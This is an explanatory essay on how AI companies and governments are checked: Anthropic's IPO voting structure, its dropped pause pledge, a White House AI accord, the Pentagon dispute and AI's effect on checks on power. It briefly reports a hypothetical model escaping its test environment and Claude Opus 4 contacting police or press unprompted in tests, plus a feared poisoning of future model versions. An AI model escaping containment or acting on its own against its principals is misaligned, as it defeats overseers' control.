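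Anthropic's planned stock market listing changes who can override the trust. In October 2026 the company published its S-1, the document a company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. A single Class F share carries 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters. It belongs to Founder LLC, whose members are seven co-founders, including Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president. Public investors get ordinary Class A shares, which together carry the other 49.9%, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Google and Amazon get shares with almost no votes, so they could not simply vote to remove the trust.

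The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the new terms as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Employees get votes on special matters, almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. If that reading is right, the power to override the trustees has moved from outside investors towards the people who run the company. This protects Anthropic from shareholders who would sacrifice safety for profit, but does much less to protect anyone from the founders, who could remove the trust meant to oversee them if enough employees agreed.

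Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes that four of the seven founders can cast the founders' vote, because Founder LLC decides by majority. Each remaining founder has one vote, so if four left, two of the other three could direct 50.1% of the company's votes. The special share ends only 450 days after the number of remaining founders has stayed below three for 90 days in a row, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. After that, the trust would be the dominant power. The board would also split into three groups with three-year terms, which slows down hostile bidders.

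In the meantime, the trust is less separate from the company than its design suggests. Weinberg and Pau (2026) report in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* that the trust was down to three trustees in August 2026, after Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. A trustee who might want a job at the company has a reason not to annoy it. And because the trust elects most of the board, Nasdaq's rules class Anthropic as a "controlled company" and excuse it from having an independent nominating committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, one of its founders, on that committee, which helps choose directors.

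No public clash between the trust and the founders has tested any of this. Thezvi thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. The board has a separate safety and risk committee. Its members are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official.

### One founder, most of the votes

Weinberg and Pau report that Mark Zuckerberg controls more than half of Meta's votes with less than 15% of its shares. He can do this because Meta has a class of stock with ten votes per share, while ordinary shares have one. Suppose a founder owns 14 of a company's 100 shares, all with ten votes each, and everyone else owns ordinary shares. The founder then has 140 of the 226 votes, or 62%. Any stake above one-eleventh of the shares would give the founder a majority.

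SpaceX, xAI's parent, gave Musk extra votes in the same way before it went public in June 2026. So he now has the kind of personal control there that Brockman and Sutskever didn't want him to have at OpenAI.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the directors | Who can dismiss the chief executive | Who can change the arrangement | Under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI until October 2025 | The nonprofit's board, which chose its own members | That board | That board, within charity law | Dismissed Altman and took him back within five days |
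| OpenAI since then | The foundation | The company's board | The foundation and the company, after notice to the attorneys general | Musk's lawsuit failed to undo it |
| Anthropic, under its prospectus | The trust for a majority; mainly the founders for the rest | The board | Founders and employees together, on thezvi's reading | No public test yet |
| Meta | Zuckerberg | The board, whose members he can replace | In practice, Zuckerberg | Resisted shareholders on child safety for years |
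| SpaceX, owner of xAI | Musk | The board, whose members he can replace | In practice, Musk | Listed only in June 2026 |

A founder with secure control can do good that a nervous board wouldn't, such as delaying a profitable model. But if the founder is wrong, shareholders can only complain or sell. Activists tried for years to raise children's safety at Meta's annual meetings, and the company pushed back. Pressure from outside the company worked, but it came late. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve the matter, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

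Anthropic's seven founders at least have to convince one another, but they have worked together for most of a decade and left OpenAI as a group, so they may share blind spots. Sutskever and Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, left to found companies, and neither adopted a guardian body.

### The pledge to pause

Directors and founders can also bind themselves with a written policy. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set out safeguards the company would need before its models reached certain dangerous abilities, and committed the company to pause if the safeguards weren't ready in time. This was the best-known voluntary limit in the industry, and other developers published similar policies.

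Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Anthropic now promises to publish safety roadmaps and regular reports on the risks of its models. It would still consider a delay if it believed that it led the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant, but it would no longer stop on its own while competitors carried on.

Anthropic's case rests on a real collective action problem. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that stopping alone would not help anyone if less careful rivals pressed ahead. The company also found that some protections it had planned, such as defences against the most capable state hackers, were probably more than any single developer could achieve. In its view, the old policy had assumed that governments would follow with rules for all developers, and they mostly hadn't.

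Critics answered that a promise to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company, and that Anthropic had withdrawn its promise just as that time approached. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had seen a draft and welcomed its emphasis on public reporting. But he worried that without sharp thresholds, danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm.

A pause would remove the danger from Anthropic's own models, and the company had presented the pledge as a limit on those models, though Kaplan is right that other developers' models would remain as dangerous as before. How the pledge was changed matters more to the question of checks, because under the previous version no customer, regulator or member of the public had to agree to amendments. The chief executive and a company safety officer proposed them, and the board approved them after consulting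 the trust.

Anthropic can still hold back without the pledge, as it did in November, but nobody outside the company can require it to. Thezvi notes that its prospectus treats slowing the frontier as a job for the whole industry and warns that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it uses its own AI to build better AI. Investors who buy shares on that basis will dislike long delays.

### Andy Hall on Claude's constitution

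Andy Hall, a political economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, sees the same weakness in Anthropic's document about how Claude should behave. In an extract published in The Volokh Conspiracy, he praises the January 2026 version as thoughtful but says it is "enlightened absolutism, written down", not a constitution. Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces the document, and no other institution can step in if the company abandons its principles.

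He also separates three dangers that people often conflate: a company that becomes too powerful to regulate, a government that uses AI to make opposition impossible, and an AI that escapes everyone's control. He sees Claude's constitution as aimed mainly at the third. A model with excellent values would do little to prevent the first if its maker could change those values in the next training round.

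The best reply is that a text can restrain its own author if it helps other people agree on when the author has broken it. Barry Weingast, whose work Hall recommends, argued that rulers of states respect limits when citizens can recognise a violation and act on it together. Louis XVIII of France granted the Charter of 1814 on his own authority, so by Hall's test it was barely a constitution. In July 1830 his successor, Charles X, relied on one of its articles, about the safety of the state, to suspend press freedom and dissolve a newly elected chamber. Parisians rose in defence of the Charter, and Charles abdicated a week later.

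Claude's constitution asks Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. If the company wanted such help, it might have to retrain Claude first, and staff who had read the constitution would know why.

But Parisians could read Charles's orders in the newspaper, whereas outsiders can't watch Anthropic train a model. The document also covers only the company's mainstream public models, not some that it trains for specialised uses. Unless employees speak up, Anthropic could depart from the text without outsiders noticing. Hall is therefore right that the document doesn't check Anthropic's leaders, though publishing it gives anyone who checks them in future a standard to judge them by.

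### The White House accord, layer by layer

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed on 29 September, is two pages long. It asks developers for four layers of control, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking into systems.
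2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone below and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The design has some merit, because layer 1 covers models in training and layer 4 would make it harder for directors to claim that nobody had told them. But all four layers report upwards within the company. Business Standard notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, so each developer can choose both. The wording reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) calls for an "independent" committee without defining the word. At Meta, Zuckerberg's votes would elect the committee's members.

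Suppose an auditor finds that a model broke out of its test environment, and the chief executive wants to release it anyway. The auditor tells the committee. If the committee objects, it needs the rest of the board to back it. But a chief executive who controls the board's election may soon replace the directors who object.

Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos were among those who attended the White House meeting but didn't sign the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". Its text says it may make sense to turn the measures into law later.

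Officials met the signatories again on 3 December and set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the White House statement. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put the internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027 the companies are committed to having "minimum internal standards for internal controls". They also made a weaker promise that they "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

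Companies are to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, which is awkward because an auditor needs a standard to audit against. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) reports that the signatories agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and stressed the need for auditing standards. The developers are therefore helping to write the standards, choosing their own auditors and paying them. Illinois' audit law, by contrast, will make audits a legal duty from 2028, if Congress leaves it in force.

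The accord still has some value. Companies wrote the first drafts of many technical standards that later became law, and a court or a congressional committee can demand an auditor's report that a company has on file. A useful early sign will be whether any company publishes its standards in January, or names its auditor.

### Evaluators inside the building

Outside evaluators embedded in a company could learn much more than an annual auditor. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay of 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting such evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. According to thezvi, Anthropic's prospectus keeps this commitment, though it treats slowing development as a matter for the whole industry.

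An ordinary outside tester gets a finished model for a few days or weeks and sees only what the company sends. An embedded evaluator could examine a model during training, read the logs of a failed test and ask the engineers what happened. Most public checks on unreleased models have failed for lack of information, and this access would go a long way towards solving that problem.

It wouldn't solve the other problems. The company that pledged the access can withdraw it, and an evaluator who wants to stay has a reason to be tactful. American regulators have long stationed examiners with legal powers inside the largest banks. But in 2009, David Beim of Columbia Business School reviewed the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's failures before the financial crisis and found examiners too deferential to the banks they supervised. An AI evaluator without legal powers would be in a weaker position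 than those examiners were.

Three contract terms would help: a fixed period of access that the company can't cut short, payment from a common fund, and a right to warn the government or the public without the company's approval. The right to warn matters most because it would give the evaluator a sanction against the company. Without it, the evaluator can only resign, without publicly explaining why.

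### Who could enforce the promises?

The accord creates no new legal duty, but a company that breaks a public promise can violate existing law. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids deceptive practices in commerce. Under the commission's 1983 policy, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The commission has enforced Section 5 against technology companies for decades, often over privacy policies that no law required. In 2012 Facebook settled charges that it had broken its privacy promises and accepted an order governing its conduct. In 2019 it paid $5 billion for violating that order.

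The commission could easily act against a developer that told customers an outside auditor had approved its controls when it had hired no auditor. Most of the accord's promises are harder to enforce. A company can argue that whether controls are "robust" is a matter of opinion, and that saying it "will aim" to hold a meeting is not a promise to hold it. The commission would also have to show that customers cared about the promise. A bank choosing a model to handle its accounts might well care about security audits, but a student who wants help with an essay probably wouldn't.

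Even if the Federal Trade Commission clearly wins a case, the company may face little punishment at first. Since a 2021 Supreme Court ruling, the commission has had much less power to recover money for consumers in federal court. A first case under Section 5 usually ends in an order governing the company's conduct, and large penalties follow only if the company violates that order, as Facebook did.

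The law also punishes deception, not a change of mind. When Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, it published the new policy, so customers could see that the pledge no longer applied. Likewise, if a developer announced in March that it was ending its audits, the commission probably couldn't make it keep the accord, though it could stop the developer from pretending to do so.

Investors have separate rights to sue. Buyers of newly issued shares can do so over a materially false statement in the prospectus, without proving that the company meant to deceive them. This encourages companies to make honest claims, but also modest ones. Thezvi finds that Anthropic's prospectus plays down how much the company would give up for safety, as a cautious lawyer would advise. Delaware law also lets some shareholders sue if the directors of a public benefit corporation fail to balance profit against its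 public purpose. In a listed company, they need to own 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that KSL gives for Anthropic, $2 million is about one 750,000th of the company, so many funds would qualify. However, judges defer to directors' informed and disinterested decisions, and members of the public who own no shares can't bring such a case.

The Federal Trade Commission's willingness to act depends on the president, who can now dismiss its members at will and has told the industry to police itself. State attorneys general, whom the president can't dismiss, can bring deception cases under their states' consumer protection laws without waiting for the commission.

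## What happens when a developer refuses its government?

Developers' terms of sale also limit what their customers may do. A bank that dislikes the terms can only buy elsewhere, but a government can also punish the developer for refusing to change them. The clearest example so far is the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon (the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War) over military use of Claude.

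### From contract to ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic in July 2025, worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the military was looser than its policy for ordinary customers, and by January 2026 it allowed intelligence analysis and offensive hacking. But it had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which roughly means weapons that choose and kill targets without a human decision.

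In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the military's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous killing and surveillance. Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to kill autonomously, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that the law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

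On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services. On 24 February he met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would label the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile because they imply that Claude is both too dangerous to use and too valuable to do without.

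Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain-risk designation and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would bar military suppliers from using Claude even for unrelated work such as payroll.

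Hegseth had told Amodei that other suppliers never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break. OpenAI accepted use for all lawful purposes, as xAI reportedly had for classified work a few days earlier. OpenAI said its contract also named existing laws and Pentagon policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and after criticism it added wording against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei called the deal's safety arrangements "safety theater". The full contracts are not public, so outsiders can't tell how far OpenAI's extra clauses go beyond what the law already required.

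On 3 March Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws. The analysis behind the designation was a four-page memo, dated 2 March, by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two laws and two courts

A supply-chain-risk designation excludes a supplier from covered federal contracts on security grounds. Congress gave the Pentagon this power in 2010 because it feared that foreign spies or saboteurs would tamper with military computer systems. In 2018 Congress passed a similar law for federal agencies in general, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. A supplier must challenge an order under the 2018 law directly in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, so on 9 March Anthropic filed one case there and another in San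 Francisco.

| | 2010 law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | 2018 law (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a risk | An "adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | Someone may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a system |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| Early ruling | 26 March: judge blocks the designation | 8 April: judges leave the designation in force |
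| Main ruling | 27 August: unlawful and retaliatory | 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one |
| Early December 2026 | Permanent injunction against it | In force, with a request for rehearing |

### The ruling in California

Judge Rita Lin's preliminary injunction of 26 March stopped officials from carrying out Trump's directive, Hegseth's announcement and the designation under the 2010 law. It did not require the Pentagon to use Claude. In August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything, but she rejected its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers and cleared a few agencies that had done little or nothing to carry out the measures.

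Judge Lin held that the 2010 law covers covert sabotage by an adversary, not a supplier's open insistence on contract terms. Michael's memo had warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation, but the government produced no evidence for this in court. Anthropic can't access a model once the military has installed it, and the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. The government's remaining fear was that Anthropic might secretly poison a future version, which Lin observed many other software suppliers could also do. Hegseth had also skipped steps meant to restrain him. He gave Congress no discussion of milder measures, and the risk assessment came from Michael, although the regulations required one from the under secretary for intelligence.

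To win on free speech, Anthropic had to show that its public statements were a substantial reason for the punishment. The memo said the risk had grown because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government then had to prove that it would have done the same if Anthropic had kept quiet, and it failed. Anthropic's limits had been in place for two years while officials praised Claude and gave the company a Top Secret clearance. At the hearing, the government's lawyer would not give a yes or no when Lin asked whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment.

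Lin also found that the Fifth Amendment required officials to give Anthropic notice and a chance to reply before excluding it, because there was no emergency. The government didn't defend Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic, and its lawyers conceded that no statute authorised the ban.

### The ruling in Washington

The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government from the start. In April it refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while the case ran. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of military technology during the war with Iran. So the Pentagon could keep excluding Anthropic under the 2018 law even though Lin had blocked the designation under the 2010 law.

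In September Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao upheld the designation. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), they held that to "manipulate" a system under the statute means only to arrange, operate or control it skilfully, so Anthropic's motives did not matter. CCIA, a technology trade group, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but its account quotes the opinion at length.

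Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) summarises the rest of the reasoning. The majority accepted that Anthropic can't change a model the military has already installed, but considered it enough that Anthropic trains Claude and could supply new versions. The judges also pointed to tasks Claude had refused. Lin had examined one such refusal and found that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial model, and that Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem.

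The majority agreed that Anthropic's speech was protected and that the designation harmed the company, but found "no causal connection" between the two because Hegseth had acted in response to the failed negotiations. It excused the lack of advance notice because of the war and noted that Anthropic was able to respond later. In August the same court had held that the Pentagon should have given Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, notice and a chance to reply before listing it as a Chinese military company. The American supplier therefore got less protection than the Chinese one, because the judges accepted urgency as a reason to skip advance notice in its case.

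Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, an appointee of the first President Bush, dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside nearby words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and concluded that Congress meant deliberate subversion by deceptive means. She warned that under the majority's reading, any contractor willing and able to enforce a restriction that the department considers unreasonable is certain to "manipulate" its product. Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list, which supports the majority. But if openly stated contract terms count as manipulation, the statute reaches well beyond the tampering that worried Congress.

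Both courts could be right about the statutes, since the definitions differ. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions. It is much harder for both to be right about motive, because the same official made both designations on the same day over the same dispute.

### What remains in force

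The Pentagon can continue to remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. Contractors may have to find out where they use Anthropic's products on government work, report it and stop if the Pentagon tells them to. Lawyers at Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer think that whether this extends to a contractor's own office work will depend on the case. According to ETV Bharat, the September ruling does not bar Claude from the rest of the federal government. The National Law Review reports that the injunction against the designation under the 2010 law is permanent.

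On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the panel had given the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026). That position is surprising, because the panel's ruling was the first appeal ruling on whether an AI supplier's usage limits are a security risk.

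Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full D.C. Circuit to rehear Anthropic's case because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. That is a small sample, and full courts rarely grant rehearings. Lotshaw (2026), in *DC Circ. Won't Rehear Expedited Removal Case*, reported on 2 December that the same court had just declined to revisit a ruling that let the administration expand fast-track deportations. No decision on Anthropic's petition had been reported by early December.

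### The government only has to win once

Anthropic won in court in San Francisco, but the Pentagon still excludes it. When several statutes allow the same exclusion, a supplier stays excluded until it defeats every order.

Suppose judges would strike down each such order with 60% probability, and that the rulings are independent. The government then has a 40% chance of keeping an exclusion in force with one order, 1 − 0.6² = 64% with two and 1 − 0.6³ = 78% with three. Real rulings aren't independent, because judges look at the same facts, so an extra order adds less than this. It still helps the government when the definitions differ and the cases go to different courts. Each case also leaves the supplier uncertain for months.

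Lin's rulings still made a large difference, because they let civilian agencies use Claude and a boot-maker keep its payroll software. Anthropic had estimated in court that it could lose multiple billions of dollars in 2026 revenue if all the measures stood, and the government didn't rebut this. The July 2025 agreement was worth at most $100 million a year on average, so by that estimate, all the measures together would have cost Anthropic at least 20 times as much as losing that contract.

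The measures were already hurting Anthropic's business before any judge ruled. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with concerns, and one partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Trade associations told the court that their members feared the same treatment. Lin concluded that officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic, and that the audience was presumably other AI companies and defence contractors.

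The September ruling also gives those companies a legal reason to worry. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a logistics contractor becomes a supply-chain risk if it refuses to send staff into a war zone without protection, or whether a cloud provider becomes one if it threatens to cut off a customer that hasn't paid. A court might well say no, but few contractors would want to wait half a year for that answer.

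Anthropic survived comfortably, listing on the stock market on 19 November at almost $2 trillion. The next day Michael told CNBC that the company was still "definitely" a supply-chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He complained that Anthropic forbids using Claude for battlefield management and weapons development, which is a much broader ban than the one on two uses in the court record. A smaller developer that depended on defence work could not have afforded to refuse for so long.

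### Who should decide?

The first argument for the government is accountability. Voters can remove a president and Congress can cut off a weapon's funding, but neither can dismiss Amodei. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank aligned with Trump, says a company can't expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". The second is delay. Michael told the court that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders had said officials would have to call the company in real time for an exception to either limit. A ship's captain with drones approaching can't wait for the company to answer.

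The principle would also protect the public from companies with worse judgement than Anthropic's. A supplier that can refuse to help with surveillance can also refuse to help defend an ally its chief executive dislikes. Amodei himself accepted that military decisions belong to the Pentagon, not private companies.

The opposing argument is that "lawful" may permit far more than the public would accept. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a person's long-term location records from a phone company. Federal agencies have nonetheless bought similar data from brokers without a warrant. Human analysts could use this data to follow only a limited number of people, but an AI system could combine it with purchases and social media posts for nearly everyone, and no statute clearly forbids that. No federal statute bans autonomous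 weapons either. The main limit is a Pentagon directive that requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and the Pentagon can rewrite it. OpenAI says its contract holds the Pentagon to the laws and policies in force when it signed. That would protect against a later weakening of the directive, but the Pentagon could still interpret the current version loosely.

The executive usually decides first what the law means, often in secret. From 2006 the National Security Agency collected records of most Americans' phone calls under a statute that let it obtain business records relevant to an investigation. Government lawyers considered this lawful, and judges on a secret court agreed. In 2015, two years after Edward Snowden revealed the programme, a federal appeals court held that the statute had never authorised it. A supplier that had agreed to all lawful uses of its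 product would have had little ground to object during those nine years.

These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because Anthropic, the government and Lin all agree that the Pentagon may buy from someone else. Democratic accountability is a good reason for the Pentagon to turn down terms it dislikes, but not for it to stop boot-makers from using Claude. Excluding Claude from contractors' military work is harder to judge, because if a contractor builds Claude into a targeting system, Anthropic's limits could bind the Pentagon without anyone there having agreed to them. But Lin pointed out that ordinary procurement rules already provide ways to deal with risky subcontractors, and that the Pentagon never explained why those wouldn't be enough.

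Accountability is also a better reason to let Congress decide than to let Hegseth decide. If Congress banned AI-driven mass surveillance of Americans, the ban would bind every supplier and the Pentagon, and "all lawful uses" would no longer include such surveillance. Until then, a supplier's refusal may be the only limit on a use that nobody has voted on, though it is a poor substitute for a law.

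### Contracts as a check

Anthropic had little beyond the wording of its contract to limit how the military used Claude. The company could not see the military's prompts and had no technical means to enforce its policy on a model the Pentagon had installed. If officials had used Claude for mass surveillance, Anthropic would probably have learned of it from news reports. It could then have sued, but in contract cases against the federal government, courts normally award money rather than order the government to stop.

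Anthropic's real power was to refuse to sign, and that did little to restrict the Pentagon because it had other suppliers. A refusal stops a government only if the developer's rivals also refuse or their models are much worse. But the military's conduct suggests that Claude was not easy to replace. Freedom Bunker cites a CNBC report that American forces used Anthropic's models in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed.

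Because Anthropic fought in public, Congress and voters learned that the Pentagon wanted no contractual limit on surveillance beyond existing law. The lawsuit also made Michael's memo and emails public. If Anthropic had signed, the clause would have drawn far less attention.

There is no public evidence that the Pentagon planned to use Claude for either of the refused purposes. Officials may have objected only on principle to a supplier setting limits. We also can't tell from one dispute how often governments win such fights, since a supplier that gives in quietly never reaches a court. Anthropic was unusually rich and had staked its reputation on safety, so its resistance is a poor guide to what other developers would do.

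The evidence of retaliation was unusual too. Trump and Hegseth attacked Anthropic's politics on social media before officials had written any justification, and Lin relied heavily on those posts. A judge would have much less evidence if an official declined to renew a contract and let other suppliers guess why.

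## How would more capable AI change these checks?

The main argument that AI endangers checks on power is that it could let leaders do without the people they now depend on. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms because the Pentagon wanted something from it, and rulers want things from many other people too. An order to freeze a bank account or clear a public square has no effect until somebody carries it out, and that person can refuse, stall, call a reporter or testify about it years later. Company leaders also need their staff, as OpenAI's directors learned in 2023.

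On 20 October 1973 Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Richardson refused and resigned. His deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused. The next in line, Robert Bork, dismissed Cox that evening. The refusals didn't stop Nixon, who needed only one willing official. But the public saw from them that something was badly wrong, and the outcry forced Nixon to accept a new special prosecutor within two weeks. He resigned the following August.

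The more people it takes to carry out an order, the more likely it is that at least one of them will object. Suppose an unlawful order needs 20 officials, and each has a 10% chance of refusing or leaking it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If 20 copies of one AI model do the work instead, they will tend to react alike, and the chance falls towards 10%. The 88% figure is too high for real officials, because they watch one another before taking a risk, but they still differ in conscience, ambition and politics in ways that copies of a model don't.

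### When software carries out the order

O'Keefe and colleagues expect four changes as AI systems take over work from federal employees. The most basic is less resistance to orders. Officials have some legal protection against punishment at work if they refuse to break the law, and they may face prosecution under a later president if they go along. They also have moral and political commitments. AI systems have none of these reasons to hesitate. O'Keefe and colleagues expect that, unless the law requires otherwise, agencies will use systems optimised to obey their superiors and, ultimately, the president.

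Fewer abuses would come to light if AI did the work of people who might expose them. Insiders revealed the My Lai massacre in Vietnam and the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib, and another, Edward Snowden, leaked the existence of the US phone-records programme. Engineers will probably design government AI to keep secrets, so officials may give it their most controversial work. Current models don't always keep secrets. In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 sometimes contacted the police or the press when testers told it to take initiative and showed it serious wrongdoing. But a government seems unlikely to knowingly buy a system that did this. Software can keep a fuller record of who ordered what than any official could remember, though the record only helps expose abuses if someone outside the executive can get it.

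Courts would have less time to stop government actions before they happen. Judges can now block a deportation or a seizure while officials are still organising it. If software froze 50,000 bank accounts in a minute, the owners could only sue afterwards, and winning compensation from the federal government is difficult. A judge could order the accounts reopened, but the problem is worse for acts that can't be reversed, such as publishing someone's medical records.

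Victims might also struggle to find out who acted against them. People can usually tell when the person arresting them is a federal officer, although immigration agents have recently worn masks. An AI system could break into a rival politician's email without revealing that it works for the government, and a victim who can't name the agency can't easily sue it. Human hackers already cause this problem, and AI would make it more common.

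### What a president could do with it

Besides permanent emergencies, Rozenshtein describes four ways AI could strengthen a president. He says tools available now or in the next few years could make all of them possible. Most of his examples are still hypothetical.

One possible change is near-total enforcement of the law. The United States has so many crimes and regulations that officials have to choose which violations to pursue. AI could detect almost all violations. Rozenshtein imagines a single system that identifies every person who has overstayed a visa and generates an enforcement action against each. A president could argue that the Constitution, which requires him to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed", allows or even demands this.

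Legislators chose some penalties on the assumption that most offenders would escape, and those penalties would then become much harsher in practice. If a million people a year commit an offence with a $500 fine and officials catch 2% of them, the fines come to $10 million. If officials catch everyone, the fines come to $500 million under the same law. Some people would stop offending once they knew they would be caught, so the actual increase would be smaller.

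But detection is only part of enforcement. Immigration courts already have a backlog of millions of cases, and software can't build detention centres. Total enforcement would also anger millions of voters at once. Selective enforcement seems more dangerous to protest, investigative journalism and other forms of opposition, because a government that can find an offence by almost anyone can choose to prosecute only its critics. Forethought warns of this use.

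AI could also let a government saturate public debate. The First Amendment restricts what the government may do to other people's speech but not how much the government itself says. Until now, sending more messages required more staff. Rozenshtein imagines a scandal in 2027, after which a White House system sends false crime statistics to a parent in Ohio and messages calling the investigation a partisan witch hunt to a law student next door. In his scenario, officials also persuade social media companies to show fewer posts about the hearings. As a real example, he cites leaked documents from August 2025 that describe a system built by the Chinese company GoLaxy to monitor millions of posts a day and generate personalised replies.

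American law is less permissive than he suggests. Since the 1950s Congress has barred agencies from spending money on "publicity or propaganda" that it hasn't authorised. In 2005 its auditors found that the Education Department had broken this rule by paying a commentator to promote the president's education law. But the auditors could only report the violation, and an administration can ignore a report.

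Some models would decline the most extreme work of this kind. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (2026) found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models almost never tried to persuade people on subjects such as radicalisation, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request. A government's talking points are usually far milder, so these results give little reason to expect that models would refuse to promote them.

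In national security, Rozenshtein borrows the idea of a "double black box" from Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia. The inner box is the AI system, whose reasoning even its designers can't fully explain. The outer box is official secrecy, which keeps Congress, courts and the public from examining how the government uses the system. AI's speed makes oversight even harder. In Rozenshtein's scenario, American military AI detects an intrusion into the power grid at 3:47 a.m. and disables foreign military networks within three minutes. An officer learns of it at 3:51, the president at breakfast and congressional leaders later that day from CNN.

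However, a person would have had to authorise such counterattacks in advance, at human speed. Congress could demand to see those standing instructions, or forbid some of them, before any attack began. Secrecy is therefore a bigger obstacle to oversight here than the three minutes.

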